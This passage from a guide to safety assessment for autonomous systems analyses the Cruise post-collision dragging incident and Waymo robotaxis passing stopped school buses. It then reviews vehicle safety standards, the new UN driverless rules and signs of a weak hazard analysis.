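- Options: stay still, or pull over.
- Choice: pull over.

The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Both assessments were wrong. Just before the impact, the laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, where an impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The map also mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not detect that the car was already in the right place. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification did not affect the car's response after the collision, because Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

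An analyst could have written this row without knowing the causes, so there was no need to predict the raised leg, the map error and the other car together, which nobody could reasonably have done. Cruise had already made the response to a collision a decision point, with different manoeuvres for different impacts. The analysis left out the possibility that somebody was under the car, which can follow any collision with a person.

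The row describes a hazard even when the belief about the impact is true, because a person hit by the side of a car can fall under its wheels. Better detection of the point of impact would therefore not be enough. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. A similar requirement for the car would keep it still after contact with a person until somebody had checked. The team would then have to analyse that stop too, because the car might be blocking an ambulance.

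### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its driverless cars had stopped or slowed for such buses and then driven on. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case in Austin in which an automated vehicle also chose to drive on, but for a different reason.

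| Date | Real-world state | Belief state | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | The car is in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle | Stay; proceed | Proceed |
| 12 January 2026 | A bus is picking up pupils, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out | The bus's signals are not active, according to a remote assistant | Stay; proceed | Proceed |

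In the 2025 cases, the car's goal of waiting for the bus conflicted with its goal of not holding up priority vehicles. The car should have stayed where it was even if it had been in the way. Analysts could have found this with very little foresight by asking which goal took priority when both applied.

Tests might have missed this hazard. The software already had the rule about priority vehicles, but the cars only began to drive on after a release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The hazard's row in the analysis would have been just as valid before that release, but a test would probably have shown nothing. An assessor should therefore check which version of the software each test result applies to.

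The failures were also rare. Waymo attributes 12 citations to this behaviour over about seven weeks. The company says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, about one encounter in 1,750 led to a citation. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 encounters would more likely than not have shown no failure. Some failures probably led to no citation, so the true failure rate may have been higher.

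Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the regulator began its inquiry after a media report of a car passing a bus in Atlanta that day. The file lists no crashes or injuries, so an assessor who looked only at collision figures would have seen nothing wrong.

Waymo updated every affected car in November 2025 so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. In the January case, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. An analysis team could have identified the possibility of a wrong answer by applying a guide word to the assistant's reply, since a wrong answer is as foreseeable as a late one.

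SACE leaves the car's belief out of a hazardous scenario, so the single entry "the car is waiting for a school bus with its signals on, and it proceeds" covers both cases. A team that had recorded "the car thinks it is in the bus's way" could have closed the entry in November, two months before the Austin case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it.

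Some records do not separate errors in what a system believed from errors in what it chose to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with chains and gates to how Waymo's system detected the object "or" how it responded. An assessor should ask which it was, because the remedies differ.

### What standards and rules ask to see

For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as address known ones. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product, lists many topics to address, and calls for independent assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used for training. Standards bodies revise these documents, so an assessor should confirm that the safety case cites the current edition.

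The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries may still have to act before the rules bind anybody. Canada, for example, must first put them into domestic regulation, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. An assessor working under them would expect to see:

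- an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, as UN News (2026) reports
- a safety case, with results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)
- evidence that the simulations are credible
- a plan for monitoring vehicles in use and reporting what happens to them
- a demonstration that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

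The drafts relied more on these documents than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits unforeseen hazards, since a fixed test can cover only known ones, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement. In its report on Tempe, the NTSB criticised earlier US guidance for providing no way to judge whether a developer's safety processes were appropriate.

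The human benchmark would have separated the San Francisco collision from what the car did next. By Exponent's account, a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian but would not then have driven on. In Austin, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but the UN benchmark is a careful driver, not an average one.

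These road rules don't apply to a robot in a university corridor. For such robots, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about autonomous inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted evidence that included a systematic hazard analysis, explicit assumptions about the robot and its environment, and coverage of fallback modes as well as normal operation. They also wanted proof that operators can intervene when needed and that the safety system is independent of the AI. They thought the amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's job. These views are not legal requirements, but a team could use them to plan its safety case before a regulator asks for one.

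### Signs of a weak analysis

An assessor rarely has time to repeat the work. A quicker check is to trace a few items in both directions: from a feature of the domain model through a scenario to a requirement, and from a requirement back to the scenario that justifies it. The following signs call for a closer look:

| Sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| No row in which stopping or waiting is hazardous | The team assumed that stopping is always safe |
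| A requirement that traces to no scenario | Somebody copied it from another project, or the scenario is missing |
| A scenario that leads to no requirement and has no stated reason for this | The team found the hazard and then lost track of it |
| Everybody in the scenarios obeys the rules | The domain model describes how people should behave, as in Tempe |
| Every cause is a missed detection | The team did not consider bad choices based on true beliefs |
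| The rows end at the collision or the fallback | Nobody analysed what the system does next, as in San Francisco |
| A person's answer counts as a safeguard, with no row for a wrong or late one | The team treated the person as infallible |
| The analysis is older than the software | A later change may have made a harmless rule dangerous |
| "Not possible" appears without a reason | The team may have ruled out a case because of how it worded the option |

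A validation report that records no gaps is suspicious. The reviewers may have searched well and found nothing because the analysis was thorough, but the assessor should still ask them what they tried, how long they spent and what they would have counted as a gap. If they cannot answer, the assessor should send the analysis back for another review.
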